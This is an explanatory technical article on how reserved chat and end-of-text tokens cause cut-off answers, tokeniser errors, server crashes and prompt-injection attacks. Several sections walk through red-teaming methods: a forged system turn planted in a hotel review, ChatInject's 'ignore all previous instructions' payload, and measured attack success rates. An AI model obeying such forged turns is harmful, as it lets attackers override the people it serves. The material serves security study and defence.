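The second measurement used LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model whose internals researchers can inspect. As a token was repeated, its attention query in the last layer (the vector that determines which positions it attends to) quickly became similar to that of the start token, which Nasr and colleagues treat as LLaMA's counterpart to OpenAI's end-of-text token. Similar queries suggest similar internal states but do not prove that the model predicts the same next words. LLaMA 7B also stopped repeating the word without revealing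 any training data.

In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) examined the mechanism more closely in LLaMA 2. Heads in the first attention layer attend more to tokens that differ from the current one. As a side effect, the layer identifies the first token, which can attend only to itself. Tokens in a long run of identical tokens have almost nothing different to attend to, so the layer marks them as if each were the first. A few neurons in a later layer then turn these tokens into attention sinks.

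This would also explain why multi-token words are safe, since each token always has a different one nearby. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports a compatible result for LLaMA and Mistral models, where the first position stops being a sink when the whole input is one repeated token. In such an input, the first position doesn't stand out because every other position looks like it.

Yona and colleagues needed about 450 repetitions to produce sinks in LLaMA 1, 1,000 in LLaMA 2 and 4,000 in Llama 3. They corrected the problem by overwriting the activity of the neurons responsible, which changed three models' scores on five standard benchmarks by less than two percentage points. The intervention is stronger evidence than the similarity of two vectors because it shows that these neurons help cause the failure.

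Yona and colleagues' results support one part of the 2023 hypothesis, that repeated tokens resemble the beginning of a sequence. But the mechanism responds to any first token, special or not, so the results do not show that repetition imitates the end-of-text token specifically. They also do not explain how the false sinks lead a model to reveal training data, and some words never produced sinks in LLaMA 2.

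### The same marker as text, in prompts and in training data

When the tokeniser reads ‹|endoftext|› as ordinary subwords, the model receives pieces that appear in many ordinary sentences in its training data. It can quote the marker, explain what it does or find it in a program, as it would any other unusual string. It may still recognise the marker as a sign that something has ended, but it has to infer this from the wording. *Little Bobby ‹|endoftext|›* (Carlini, 2023) notes that GPT-4 ignored the marker in a user's message and changed the subject only when it wrote the marker itself.

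A model can learn to discuss markers from the many manuals, forum posts and code files that mention them, if that text survives the preparation of the training data. The developer's tokeniser settings affect how markers in this text are processed, as they do in a user's message.

| Treatment of a marker string in a training document | What the model learns from it |
|---|---|
| The tokeniser converts it to the reserved id | A false boundary, with the same subject continuing on the other side |
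| The tokeniser splits it into ordinary subwords | How people write about the marker |
| A filter removes the marker or the document | Nothing about the marker as text |

Every training document adds a real boundary, so a few false ones should hardly weaken the token's general meaning. They could do more harm to what the model knows about tokenisers, because an explanation of the marker would break off wherever the marker appears. Intra-document masking can make this worse. If the software finds boundaries by searching the token stream for end-of-text ids, a false boundary also stops the second half of the explanation from attending to the first. The mask in *Regret Pre-training* uses each document's recorded length, so it would avoid this.

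The safest order is to encode each document as plain text and then append the real end-of-text id. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes such a pipeline, which tokenises each piece of text "without special tokens" and adds the end-of-text token after each document's last piece. However, that phrase may mean only that the tokeniser adds no special tokens of its own. In that case, with Hugging Face's defaults, an end-of-text marker quoted in a tutorial would still become a document boundary.

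## When the model writes the marker itself: cut-off answers and unrelated text

The stopping rule checks only the tokens that a model generates, so a marker in a user's message can end an answer only if the model repeats it. Someone who asks a chatbot to quote a log file, translate a tutorial or repair a chat template may be asking it to write the token that ends its answer.

### Tracing one cut-off answer

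Suppose a user asks a Qwen 3 chat model to correct the spelling in "The tokn ‹|im_end|› closes a mesage." The software uses Hugging Face's default tokeniser settings and stops generating when the model produces token id 151645 (‹|im_end|›) or 151643 (‹|endoftext|›).

1. The chat template joins the user's message and its own markers into one string.
2. The tokeniser converts every ‹|im_end|› in that string to 151645, including the one the user typed.
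3. The model generates "The" and " token".
4. A faithful correction continues with the marker. In the prompt the marker is a single token, so the model copies it by generating 151645.
5. The software compares 151645 with its stop ids, finds a match and ends generation.
6. It removes the end token from the text and sends the user "The token".

Generation stops when the model produces the end token, and nothing in the loop tests whether the sentence is complete, so an answer can stop mid-sentence. *Utilities for Generation*, from Hugging Face, gives an example with GPT-2 in which a setting raises the end token's score after a chosen position. When the increase is steep, the output breaks off at "How To Start A Social Network which". Another example on the page forces the model to generate the end token first, so the answer is empty.

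Encoding the user's message safely makes a cut-off less likely. If the prompt contains the marker as ordinary subwords, the model can copy them one at a time without generating a stop id. But the tokeniser's settings control only what enters the model, which can still generate a reserved id. A sample response in OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for its chat API, lists the two most likely tokens at each step. After "Hello!", these are " How", followed by an end marker with a probability of about 1 in 57,000 (a log probability of −10.95).

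The model may be far more likely to write a marker where the sentence requires one. Training can add to this if the developer's tokeniser converted the markers in tutorials to reserved ids, because the model has then learned to complete a phrase such as "the special token called" with the real token.

### GPT-4 and the text on obesity

When the model writes an end token, generation stops only if that token is in the list of stop ids. Otherwise the answer continues, possibly on another subject. Nicholas Carlini, who helped develop the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT, came across this in July 2023 while using GPT-4 to write code. He had asked about GPT-2's tokeniser, and partway through its answer the model began to write about obesity.

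Typing ‹|endoftext|› into the message did not have this effect, as GPT-4 ignored the marker. In *Little Bobby ‹|endoftext|›*, Carlini (2023) explained that he therefore had the model remove the spaces from a spaced-out marker, so that it wrote the marker itself. The spaced-out version matches no entry in the tokeniser's table, and a filter that looks for the exact string would miss it. If the output contained a reserved id, the model must have produced it.

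Carlini's explanation, which he labelled speculation, was that the base model used the end-of-text token to separate documents, chat training used a different token to end a message, and OpenAI's software stopped only on the message-ending token. The model would then continue past an end-of-text token and start a new document, as it had learned to do in pre-training.

His guess fits the symptoms well. If the software had stopped on the end-of-text token, the answer would have broken off. If the model had spelled the marker in ordinary subwords, the marker would have appeared on screen and the answer would probably have stayed on its subject. The same kind of mismatch still occurs in other software. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) describes a program that restricts which tokens a model may generate and combines all the end tokens into one set, because allowing one end token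 when generation stops only on a different one "runs every example to the token budget". Still, only OpenAI could confirm what happened in GPT-4, and Carlini reports no confirmation.

He also sketched an attack on a chatbot that automatically inserts users' data into its prompt, and loosely compared the attack to null-string injection. In some programming languages, a null character marks the end of a string, so an attacker can insert one to make a program ignore whatever follows.

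Carlini told OpenAI about the fault on 18 July 2023 and published it on 3 August. OpenAI replied that it was not worried about anyone exploiting the fault, and Carlini wrote that it was "not really an exploit". For a person chatting with the model, the damage is one useless answer. The risk is greater when a program acts on the answer without anyone reading it.

### Early reports from ChatGPT users

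Other users had already reported the problem in *ChatGPT struggles to express the end of text token*, an undated OpenAI forum thread whose topic number places it before late March 2023. The thread reproduces an answer in which ChatGPT, explaining special tokens, printed ‹|startoftext|› but broke off after an opening quotation mark, where ‹|endoftext|› should have followed. GPT-2 has a reserved id for the end marker but none for the start marker. If the same was true of ChatGPT's model, it could write the start marker only as ordinary text.

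Here the output seems to have stopped at the end-of-text token, whereas GPT-4 seems to have continued past it a few months later. Both readings can be right, since the two cases may have involved different models or different versions of the serving software.

Around the same time, users found that ChatGPT treated a message containing only the marker as empty, and that the marker disappeared from their messages when they refreshed the page. One suspicion was that OpenAI's servers deleted the marker before the model received the text. That would explain why GPT-4 ignored the marker when Carlini typed it. These are anecdotes about a product that OpenAI has since changed many times, so they are weak evidence about ChatGPT today.

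A chatbot can also break off at a particular word for reasons unrelated to special tokens. Willison (2024), in *3rd December 2024*, passed on a report that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to print one of six people's names. Several of them had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. The fault affected the consumer apps but not OpenAI's API. An answer that always fails at the same place doesn't prove that the model generated a reserved id.

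### Three causes of missing text

Text can go missing because generation stopped on a token id, because it stopped on a matching string, or because the decoder left something out when it turned the ids back into text. The current vLLM documentation lists separate settings for each.

A developer who runs the model can test whether an end token came too early by repeating the request with vLLM's `ignore_eos` option, which makes generation continue past the token. If the rest of the corrected sentence appears, the token came too early. The test can also produce unrelated text, as GPT-4 did, so it works best with a short answer whose correct ending the developer already knows.

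A stop string is matched against the output text. In an example on OpenAI's help page on stop sequences, a model is about to write "Hello world" with "world" as the stop string, so the user receives only "Hello". A safe tokeniser does not prevent this kind of cut-off. Suppose a developer has added ‹|im_end|› as a stop string to catch answers that run on. If the model quotes the marker in ordinary subwords, none of them is a stop id, but together they spell the stop string and end the answer. Modular's *EOSTracker*, part of a serving engine, tests for sequences of ids as well as single ids and strings, so a developer could also make it stop on the particular subwords that spell a marker.

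OpenAI's chat API accepts up to four stop strings, but not for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. In *Does gpt 5.4 not support "stop" sequences with the chat.completions api?*, a developer reports that GPT-5.4 also rejects the `stop` parameter. *Does Responses API support `stop` parameter or not?* contains a similar report about OpenAI's newer Responses API. A user in *I'm getting “400 Unsupported parameter”* guesses that this is because a reasoning model might mention the stop string in its hidden reasoning, which would end the response before the visible answer starts. OpenAI has not confirmed this in the thread, but it could happen on any server that searches the reasoning for stop strings.

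Decoding can remove text the model generated. vLLM hides special tokens by default, and many of the examples in Hugging Face's guide do the same. If a model quotes ‹|im_start|›, which normally isn't a stop id, generation continues, but the reader sees a gap where the marker should be.

Other decoders drop everything from the first end token onwards. The decoder in PyTorch's torchtune did this by default in version 0.4. Its code finds the position k of the first end token and cuts the text there only when the test `if k` passes. Python counts positions from 0 and treats 0 as false, so when the end token comes first, the code makes no cut and any tokens after it stay in the text.

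Researchers sometimes apply such a rule when they score a model. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) treats an output as ending at its first end token, or at the first padding token if there is no end token. This is reasonable for the small models in that study, which produce sequences of letters. If a model had to quote end tokens, the same rule would cut off part of the correct answer.

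| Cause | What the reader sees | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on a token id | The answer ends where the marker should be | Repeat the request with `ignore_eos` |
| Stop on a string | The answer ends where the string should be | Remove the stop string |
| Decoder hides special tokens | The marker is missing, but the text after it remains | Turn off `skip_special_tokens` |
| Decoder cuts at an end token | The answer ends there, although the model may have generated more | Look at the raw token ids |

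An answer cut off by a length limit can look much the same. By default, vLLM's sampling settings allow only 16 generated tokens per answer. vLLM can also end generation when it detects a repeating pattern, although this option is off by default. When it is on, a request for a long list of identical markers could trigger it without the model producing an end token.

### What commercial APIs report

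Customers of a commercial API usually can't change the decoder or ignore the end token, so they have to rely on a field that gives the reason generation stopped.

OpenAI's chat API returns "stop" both when the model reaches a natural end and when it writes one of the developer's stop strings, so the value doesn't show which happened. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the two cases separately, as `end_turn` and `stop_sequence`, and another field gives the matched string. AWS's *MessageStopEvent* also lists separate values for Amazon's Bedrock service. According to an automated answer in *How can I determine which specific stop token triggered the termination?*, vLLM's response includes the stop string or token id that ended the output.

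Even with the more detailed fields, software cannot distinguish a finished answer from one that ended because the model generated its normal end token while quoting a marker. Anthropic defines `end_turn` as meaning that Claude completed its response naturally, and advises developers to use that response. Its sample code adds a notice to answers that hit a length limit, but treats those that end with `end_turn` or `stop_sequence` as complete.

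Anthropic also describes empty responses of two or three tokens that end with `end_turn`, but attributes them to other causes, such as a developer adding text immediately after a tool result. An empty answer alone is therefore poor evidence that the input contains a marker.

None of these pages describes what ChatGPT or Claude does when a user asks it to print its own end marker. Published tests of the current apps are hard to find, and the reports from 2023 are too old to show what the apps do now. A company could delete the marker from the input, encode it as ordinary subwords or prevent the model from generating the reserved id mid-answer, and an outsider would have difficulty telling which.

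### The delimiter fidelity probe

The evidence is better for downloadable models. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues published the delimiter fidelity probe, which tests how well models handle text that contains their own markers. Each of its 200 items puts a context line and a short transcript into a user message, and the transcript uses two of the model's own markers. In one example, a log entry records that a gateway has saved a prompt to an audit log. The saved prompt follows, with a system message, a question about the capital of Peru, and each of the two markers twice.

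Four tasks use the same blocks. Where a task requires it, the system message explains what a delimiter is, but it never contains one, so it adds no reserved ids. The scores are averages over five models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and OpenAI, with standard tokenisation.

| Task | Correct answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | The whole block, character for character | 6.8% |
| First | The first marker in the block | 20.0% |
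| Count | The number of markers | 6.4% |
| Redact | The block with each marker replaced by "REDACTED" | 0.8% |
| All | | 8.5% |

With the same tokenisation, the models averaged 89.1% on 296 ordinary questions about sentiment, logic and short passages, so a general lack of ability does not explain the failures. The length limit does not explain them either, since only 0.42% of all generations in the study reached it.

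Yang and colleagues attribute the low score to the output, since the model has to generate an id that ends its turn in order to reproduce a marker. This explains failures on the copying task and many on the task of naming the first marker. It doesn't explain why the counting and redaction tasks have the lowest scores, because a correct count is just a number and a correctly redacted block contains no markers.

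The input is the more likely cause there. Standard tokenisation turns the markers in the block into real boundaries, so the model receives what looks like several messages instead of one. It may count only some of the markers, or answer the question about Peru. When Yang and colleagues encoded the same markers as ordinary subwords, the overall score rose to 59.9%, so reserved ids caused most of the failures, either in the input or in the output.

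Decoding may also have lowered two of the scores. The study ran its models on vLLM, which omits special tokens from its output text by default. If Yang and colleagues kept that default, a model could have copied a marker correctly and still been marked wrong because the marker was missing from the scored text. The counting and redaction scores are less likely to be affected because their correct answers contain no special tokens.

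The blocks are synthetic and dense with markers. They show what can happen to such text, but not how often such text appears in a company's documents or customer emails. Most messages contain no markers, and the probe's results don't apply to those.

### Summarisers, graders and moderation tools

Programs that routinely process untrusted text are more exposed than a person in a chat, who can notice that a sentence breaks off and ask again. The program often receives only a short answer and a stop reason that suggests success.

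If a summariser quotes a marker from a web page, its summary can end at the quotation. Someone who controls the page could use this to keep facts out of the summary by putting the marker in a title that the summary is likely to repeat before it reaches those facts. This works only if the model quotes the marker instead of paraphrasing around it.

When a model grading a student's work quotes the work before giving a score, copying a marker from it can end the reply before the score appears. The surrounding software may then record a zero, try again or use a default score, and a generous default would reward the student. Giving the score first avoids this problem, but the model then has to choose the score before writing out its reasons.

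Software that publishes any text a moderation tool hasn't explicitly rejected would treat a cut-off reply from the tool as approval. It is safer to hold back any text for which the tool returns no complete verdict.

Developers can detect many cut-offs by requiring every reply to end with a fixed field and rejecting replies that lack it. OpenAI's structured outputs, which make the model follow a developer-supplied format, are useful for this. But the check only shows that the reply is complete. The probe's counting task requires only an integer, so a wrong count would still pass any format check.

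Retrying may not help. For empty responses, Anthropic suggests adding a new user message such as "Please continue" as a last resort. But if the answer broke off because the model had to quote its end token, it still has to write that token next, so the second attempt may end in the same place.

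## Errors and crashes in the software around the model

A marker in a user's text can also cause a failure before the model generates anything, by breaking the software that counts tokens, splits documents or prepares images. Sometimes a job just stops with an error message, but in the worst case researchers have demonstrated, a single chat message crashes a server that many people share.

### Counting tokens and splitting documents

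Applications count tokens to estimate a price, check that a prompt fits the model's context, or cut a long document into pieces. LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, has a text splitter that measures each piece with tiktoken. Developers can set tiktoken's two parameters, but the splitter keeps the strict defaults, which are an empty set for `allowed_special` and "all" for `disallowed_special`. With these defaults, one marker in the text stops the whole job unless the developer has written code to catch tiktoken's error.

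The encoding determines which markers cause the error. The splitter uses the GPT-2 encoding by default, whose only special token is ‹|endoftext|›, so ‹|im_end|› in a document causes no error. Newer encodings reserve more strings, so a document can start to fail after a developer switches to a newer model.

Questions that users typed could trigger the same error. LangChain's *Add allowed and disallowed special arguments to BaseOpenAI*, a code change from about 2023, describes a program that answered questions from stored documents and broke on ‹|endofprompt|›. The error came from the token-counting function, whose settings the developer had no way to change. The code change added parameters for allowed and disallowed special tokens but kept the strict defaults, so a program that didn't set them would still fail.

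A token counter doesn't need the protection of tiktoken's error, because it never sends the ids to a model. It can safely treat every marker as ordinary text, although its count may then differ from the server's. GPT-2's end-of-text marker is one token when encoded as a special token and seven when encoded as ordinary text, so a file with 1,000 of them adds either 1,000 or 7,000 tokens to the count.

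Other projects have had the same fault. LiteLLM, a library that offers one interface to many companies' models, changed its token counter in about October 2024 because ‹|endoftext|› in a string raised an error. FergusFettes (2024), in *Add allowed-special*, proposed a similar fix after ttok, a command-line token counter, failed on a file. tiktoken reports the problem as a ValueError, which Python programs use for many kinds of bad input, so catching this error alone is awkward. OpenAI's issue list for tiktoken includes a May 2024 request for a separate error type.

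### Coding agents that stop at a file

Source code for language model software often contains markers, and coding agents need to read that code. quan-ngo-ts, in *[Bug][Severe]: Disallowed special token found*, asked the coding agent Auggie to view a JavaScript file that contained ‹|im_end|›. The agent stopped, and the marker was listed as the reason in its log.

A user of Sourcegraph, which makes code-search and coding tools, received the same message about ‹|im_start|›. The user, krzysztop, was working on a repository for learning about language models and asked in *Disallowed special token found* how to allow the markers. krzysztop was told that the refusal is a guardrail against prompt injection and is "by design", and then suggested escaping the markers, much as web pages replace characters that a browser would otherwise interpret as code.

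Refusing a file prevents its markers from reaching the model as reserved ids, but it also means that anyone who can edit the file can add a marker to keep an agent from reading it. A marker in a code comment would not affect the program, so a reviewer might see no reason to remove it.

### Image placeholders without an image

Ding, Xu and colleagues presented a more serious failure in *Token Injection*, at the security conference Black Hat Europe 2025. They sent text-only requests containing the written form of the reserved tokens for an image or a video, which crashed the model-running software vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and Ollama.

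A model that accepts images receives each one as a grid of small patches. In Qwen2.5-VL, the vision model in the vLLM and TensorRT-LLM demonstrations, a grid has a length in time, a height and a width. The server stores these three numbers for every image or video and uses them to calculate a position for each patch. In simplified form, the step that failed in vLLM is this:

```
grids = sizes of the images attached to the request
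count = number of image placeholders found in ids
for k from 0 to count - 1:
    t, h, w = grids[k]
    calculate positions from t, h, w
```

The code works only if `count` is no larger than the number of grids. When a user types a placeholder and attaches nothing, `count` is 1 and `grids` is empty, so Python raises an error at the first lookup, `grids[0]`.

A typed placeholder was hard to distinguish from a real one, because vLLM itself supplies the placeholder for an attached video as text.

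The vLLM developers' advisory, *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via Special-Token Placeholders* (GitHub, 2026), confirms that the code did not check the index before using it. (DoS stands for denial of service, an attack that makes a service unavailable.) On vLLM 0.10.0, the request returned a general server error. In some deployments the worker, the process that runs the model, also exited, and capacity remained reduced until someone restarted the worker by hand.

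vLLM does detect the opposite mismatch. In the forum thread *Qwen 2.5 Image inference error*, a user attached an image but the prompt contained no placeholder. vLLM reported that it had expected one place for one image and found none, and suggested that the user had forgotten the placeholder token.

### TensorRT-LLM and Ollama

TensorRT-LLM is Nvidia's software for running language models on its own graphics processors (GPUs). It contained a similar lookup, but Ding and colleagues needed two requests to make it fail. The first damaged the server's record of its own state, and the second crashed the GPU worker.

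The server processes long prompts in chunks and records how far each request has got. After the failed lookup, it tried to advance a request to its next chunk although the request had already left the prompt-reading stage. An internal check caught this and raised an error. A GPU calculation then failed. According to the error message in the speakers' slides, the program may report such failures somewhere other than where they occurred, so an operator reading the log could easily suspect the wrong code.

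Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, crashed with a segmentation fault after a single request to Google's Gemma 3. The operating system stopped the program because it tried to access memory it was not allowed to use. Python raises an error when a list index is out of range, but compiled code without such a check may use whatever lies at the calculated address. Such memory errors can sometimes let an attacker do more than crash a program, and the speakers warn of "further exploitation", but they demonstrated only the crash.

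They also call token injection "universal", which is too broad for these crashes, since they happen only with models that accept images or video. GitHub's advisory limits the vLLM flaw to deployments of such models.

### Why other users lose their answers

A server normally runs many users' requests through the model together to make better use of an expensive GPU. Ding and colleagues say one instance may serve hundreds of people. If the software confines the error to the request that caused it, only the sender gets an error message. If the error ends the process, everyone whose request was in progress loses the answer, and new requests fail until the process restarts. The speakers found both outcomes among the open-source frameworks they tested.

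OSV, a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, describes the second outcome for a different vLLM flaw. A certain sequence of requests made vLLM pass −1 to the model as a token id, which crashed the engine on the GPU. The crash ended the other requests in progress, and later ones could not finish until the worker restarted. No typed marker was involved. Other users were affected because their requests shared the process that crashed, which would be true whatever caused the crash.

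### What the vendors did

Ding and colleagues reported their findings in July and August 2025 and listed the responses in their slides.

| Vendor or project | Reported | Response listed by the speakers |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | August 2025 | Fixed |
| SGLang | August 2025 | No response |
| TensorRT-LLM | August 2025 | No response |
| Hugging Face TGI | August 2025 | No response |
| Ollama | August 2025 | No response |
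| MLX | August 2025 | Not a vulnerability |
| Google | July 2025 | Fixed |
| Nvidia | August 2025 | Fixed |
| Microsoft | August 2025 | Fixed |
| Meta | August 2025 | Self-inflicted denial of service |

Nvidia appears twice because the speakers separately tested TensorRT-LLM, which it develops, and NIM, a packaged service it sells for running models. A fix in one product evidently did not resolve the report about the other.

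The entry for vLLM may have given operators false confidence. GitHub published the advisory on 5 May 2026, months after the talk, and lists every version from 0.6.1 up to, but not including, 0.20.0 as vulnerable. Perhaps an earlier change fixed only part of the problem. Either way, the version number in the advisory is the safer guide for operators.

The reporters rated the flaw "High", while GitHub rated it moderate, at 6.5 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database gives it 7.5, according to a record at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-incident response centre. The two scores differ only because GitHub's assumes that an attacker needs a basic account on the server, although its advisory calls the attack unauthenticated. Whether an account is needed depends on how the operator has set up the server, so the higher score suits a server that is open to the public. CIRCL's record lists no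 known exploitation.

For the other open-source projects, it is hard to find a public advisory that clearly matches the speakers' reports. INCIBE (2026), Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a TensorRT-LLM flaw from July 2026 in which a request through the chat interface can trigger an internal check and stop the service. This resembles the reported crash but is probably a different flaw, because INCIBE places the check in the code that chooses the next token, while the error in the slides occurred when the program processed the prompt. A July 2026 note on SGLang by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, includes flaws that let attackers run code or read local files, which are also separate problems. Projects can fix a bug without publishing an advisory, so the lack of one doesn't prove that a program is still vulnerable.

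### The search for leaks between users

After the crashes, Ding and colleagues built a fuzzer, a program that sends large numbers of generated inputs and checks for unexpected behaviour. They used it to look for ways to read or change other users' conversations, but found none.

The speakers called this a black-box test, since the fuzzer could observe only what the server returned, and said that deeper research was needed. Such a fuzzer is good at finding crashes because they are obvious from outside. It could miss a leak in which one user's data subtly altered another user's answer, because the result might still look like a normal reply. The negative result makes a leak that is easy to find less likely, but it is weak evidence against rare ones.

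The abstract of the Black Hat talk *Token Injection* (2025) claims that special tokens can cause "inference manipulation, such as chat interruption and context pollution", as well as crashes. This claim is consistent with the fuzzer's failure if it refers to the sender's own conversation, where a typed marker can end an answer early or create a false turn. The slides contain no evidence that one customer's markers changed another customer's chat.

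Requests on a shared server can still affect one another through their timing, even without special tokens. Cybersecurity Help's *Race condition in TensorRT-LLM* (2026) describes a flaw, rated low in severity, that lets a remote user tamper with data by sending several requests at the same time.

### Model, tokeniser or server

In the vLLM case, the lookup fails while the server is still preparing the model's input, so training the model better could not prevent the error.

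Ding and colleagues blame the mixing of control tokens with user text and, like Karpathy, compare it to SQL injection. Their account suggests that the fault lies in the tokeniser. If it had split the typed placeholder into ordinary subwords, the server would have counted no images and never attempted the lookup. Hugging Face has a built-in protection, they say, but almost no open model enables it and serving frameworks fail to start when it is on.

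GitHub's advisory classifies the flaw as improper validation of an array index, which makes it an ordinary programming error in the server. Two other bugs support this view:

- In GitHub's *vLLM is vulnerable to DoS in Idefics3 vision models* (2026), an image of one pixel by one pixel crashes the whole server because the code misreads its dimensions.
- Hugging Face's server, text-generation-inference, failed on honest requests with more than one image because its own code inserted the wrong number of placeholders. In one case there were 1,024 positions to fill but data for only 512.

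A safer tokeniser would have prevented neither of those errors. The placeholder crash, though, happens only when the tokeniser converts typed text into placeholder tokens and the server doesn't compare their number with the number of attachments, so fixing either would stop it. The server needs the check even if the tokeniser is fixed, because mismatches also arise without an attacker, and comparing two numbers takes almost no computation. The check wouldn't reveal a forged turn that forms a valid sequence, though.

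Meta's response is reasonable if the failure affects only the person who typed the marker, since that person gains nothing and can start a new chat. The speakers do not give the reasons of the team behind MLX, Apple's framework for running models on its computers, but a similar argument would apply to someone who crashes a program on their own laptop.

The argument fails if the process ends on a shared server, because other customers lose their answers. It also fails when the sender did not write the marker. The person who asked Auggie to open a file did not intend to stop it, and a web page or email attachment could contain a placeholder that its reader never sees. Many chat applications resend earlier messages with every new request, so if the text stays in the history, each later request could fail the same way until the user deletes the text or starts a new chat.

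## Forged turns: what a reserved id adds to an injected instruction

Unlike a typed image placeholder, which crashes a server because the request has no image to match it, a forged turn causes no error. Its markers close one message and open the next in a valid order. If the tokeniser gives those markers their reserved ids, the model receives the injected text as a message from someone with more authority.

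### A poisoned tool result

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a hotel's reviews, one of which is an attack. The agent calls a tool that fetches the page, and the chat template puts the result into a tool turn. The table shows the sequence that reaches the model.

| Part of the sequence | Who wrote it | Role the markers give it |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a summary | user | user |
| Markers that open the tool result | chat template | tool |
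| An ordinary review | hotel guest | tool |
| Markers that close the tool turn and open a system turn, then an instruction | attacker | system |
| Markers that close the system turn and open a user turn | attacker | user |
| Markers that close the turn and open the answer | chat template | assistant |

The attacker's last markers reopen the user turn. The template always adds a closing marker after a tool result, and that marker then closes the reopened turn, which keeps the sequence well formed.

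Developers increasingly train agents to prioritize instructions by role, so moving an instruction from the review into a forged system turn raises it from the lowest priority to the highest. The attacker doesn't need to argue with the model or see the rest of the conversation.

Players of an online game experimented with turn markers years before researchers measured forged turns in agents. In *Tensor Trust*, Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) collected more than 126,000 attacks from a game in which some players wrote prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo to protect an imaginary bank account, and others tried to make the model grant access. Some players began their attacks with ‹|im_start|› so that the defender's text would seem unrelated. Others found that asking the model to output ‹|im_end|› often made OpenAI's API return an error partway through the answer, which a defender could use to block attacks.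 OpenAI's chat interface should not have let anyone enter the real token, so Toyer and colleagues suspected some other part of the serving software. The players eventually settled on blocks of repeated characters instead of markers.

### ChatInject

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) measured how much a forged turn helps an attacker. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks such as booking travel or paying bills while some of the data they read contains an attacker's instruction. In the plain version of the attack, the injected text was an order to ignore all previous instructions, followed by the attacker's task. The forged version kept the same words but used the target model's own markers to present the order as a system turn and the task as a user turn.

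Replacing the plain injection with forged turns raised the average attack success rate across six models with public templates from 5.18% to 32.05%. The rate rose from 0.3% to 51.4% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 17.5% to 54.8% for the largest Qwen3 model. The attacks also made the models less likely to complete the users' own tasks. The Qwen3 model completed 80.7% of them without an attack, 50.9% with the plain injection and 28.3% with the forged turns.

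Forged markers also let an attacker invent a conversation. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write seven-turn dialogues in which a user and an assistant gradually agree that the harmful step is necessary, and placed each dialogue inside a single tool result. With real markers, the dialogues raised the Qwen3 model's rate to 80.5%, but Llama 4's rate fell from 17.2% to 11.1%.

One of their tests suggests that the reserved ids matter. They rewrote the templates in lookalike Unicode characters, which don't match the tokeniser's table. Success fell from 54.8% to 17.5% on the Qwen3 model and from 51.4% to 0.3% on gpt-oss-120b, the same rates as the plain injection. But the rewrite changed the text as well as the ids, so success may have fallen only because the models didn't recognise the markers in unfamiliar characters. The researchers also reached all the models through hosted services, where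 they could not see which ids the software produced.

### The same text with two encodings

In September 2026, Zhan and colleagues isolated the effect of reserved ids by keeping the text of a forged turn fixed. They ran the models themselves and supplied token ids directly, so they could send the same turn once with its markers as reserved ids and once with them as ordinary subwords.

Splitting the markers also makes the prompt longer, by 15 to 17 tokens on Qwen3 and 31 to 33 on Llama-3.1. The extra tokens might weaken the attack by themselves. A control prompt therefore kept the reserved ids but broke ordinary words at the start of the tool result into unusual pieces until it had exactly as many tokens as the split version. The identity gap compares these two:

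identity gap = attack success rate with reserved ids − attack success rate with ordinary subwords, at equal token count

The cases came from InjecAgent, a benchmark that gives an agent a user's task and a simulated tool result containing an injected instruction. The attack counted as successful if the agent's next step called the attacker's tool. That tool does something damaging in "direct harm" cases and collects private data in "data stealing" cases. The table shows results for 400 cases of each type. In the "plain words" column, the injection has labels such as "System:" instead of markers.

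| Model | Attack | Reserved ids, equal token count | Ordinary subwords | Identity gap | Plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | direct harm | 83.4% | 75.3% | 8.1 | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | data stealing | 90.0% | 89.5% | 0.5 | 41.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | direct harm | 97.8% | 39.7% | 58.2 | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | data stealing | 99.2% | 49.1% | 50.2 | 53.4% |
| GLM-4.5 | direct harm | 71.1% | 11.1% | 60.0 | 0.0% |
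| GLM-4.5 | data stealing | 92.7% | 27.2% | 65.5 | 8.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | direct harm | 84.8% | 26.2% | 58.6 | 31.1% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | data stealing | 78.6% | 39.3% | 39.3 | 57.8% |

On three of the four models, the reserved ids account for most of the attack's effect. On Llama-3.1, the forged turn is less effective than an instruction in plain words when its markers are encoded as ordinary subwords. The extra tokens explain almost none of this, because the control never differed from the original attack by more than 1.7 percentage points.

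A model's result on a single case can change between runs, even with settings meant to make its output deterministic, because the server groups requests differently. Zhan and colleagues therefore ran each comparison three to five times and accepted a difference only if it was statistically significant in every run. Seven of the eight comparisons met this standard, and the exception was data stealing on Qwen3-8B.

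The gaps also persisted through several changes to the experiment. Placing the extra tokens immediately before the markers changed the gap by at most 1.4 points. Placing them immediately after the markers reduced it noticeably only on Llama-3.1, where it stayed above 40 points. A second program for running the models gave gaps of 55 points on both Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS-36B, within a point of the first program's gaps on the same cases.

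The role name mattered less than the turn boundary. Labeling the forged turn as user instead of system changed the gap by less than 3 points on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1. On GLM-4.5, however, the gap was 59.0 points for a system turn and 34.1 for a user turn, mainly because the model followed the forged user turn more often even when the markers were ordinary subwords.

### How Qwen3-8B recognises a split marker

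Qwen3-8B follows most forged turns even without reserved ids, so it must recognise the markers from their text. To test this, Zhan and colleagues capitalised the first letter of each split marker, which left its length and token count unchanged. The attack's success rate on Qwen3-8B fell by 39.1 points. On Llama-3.1 it rose by 3.4 points, so the exact spelling gave the attacker no advantage there.

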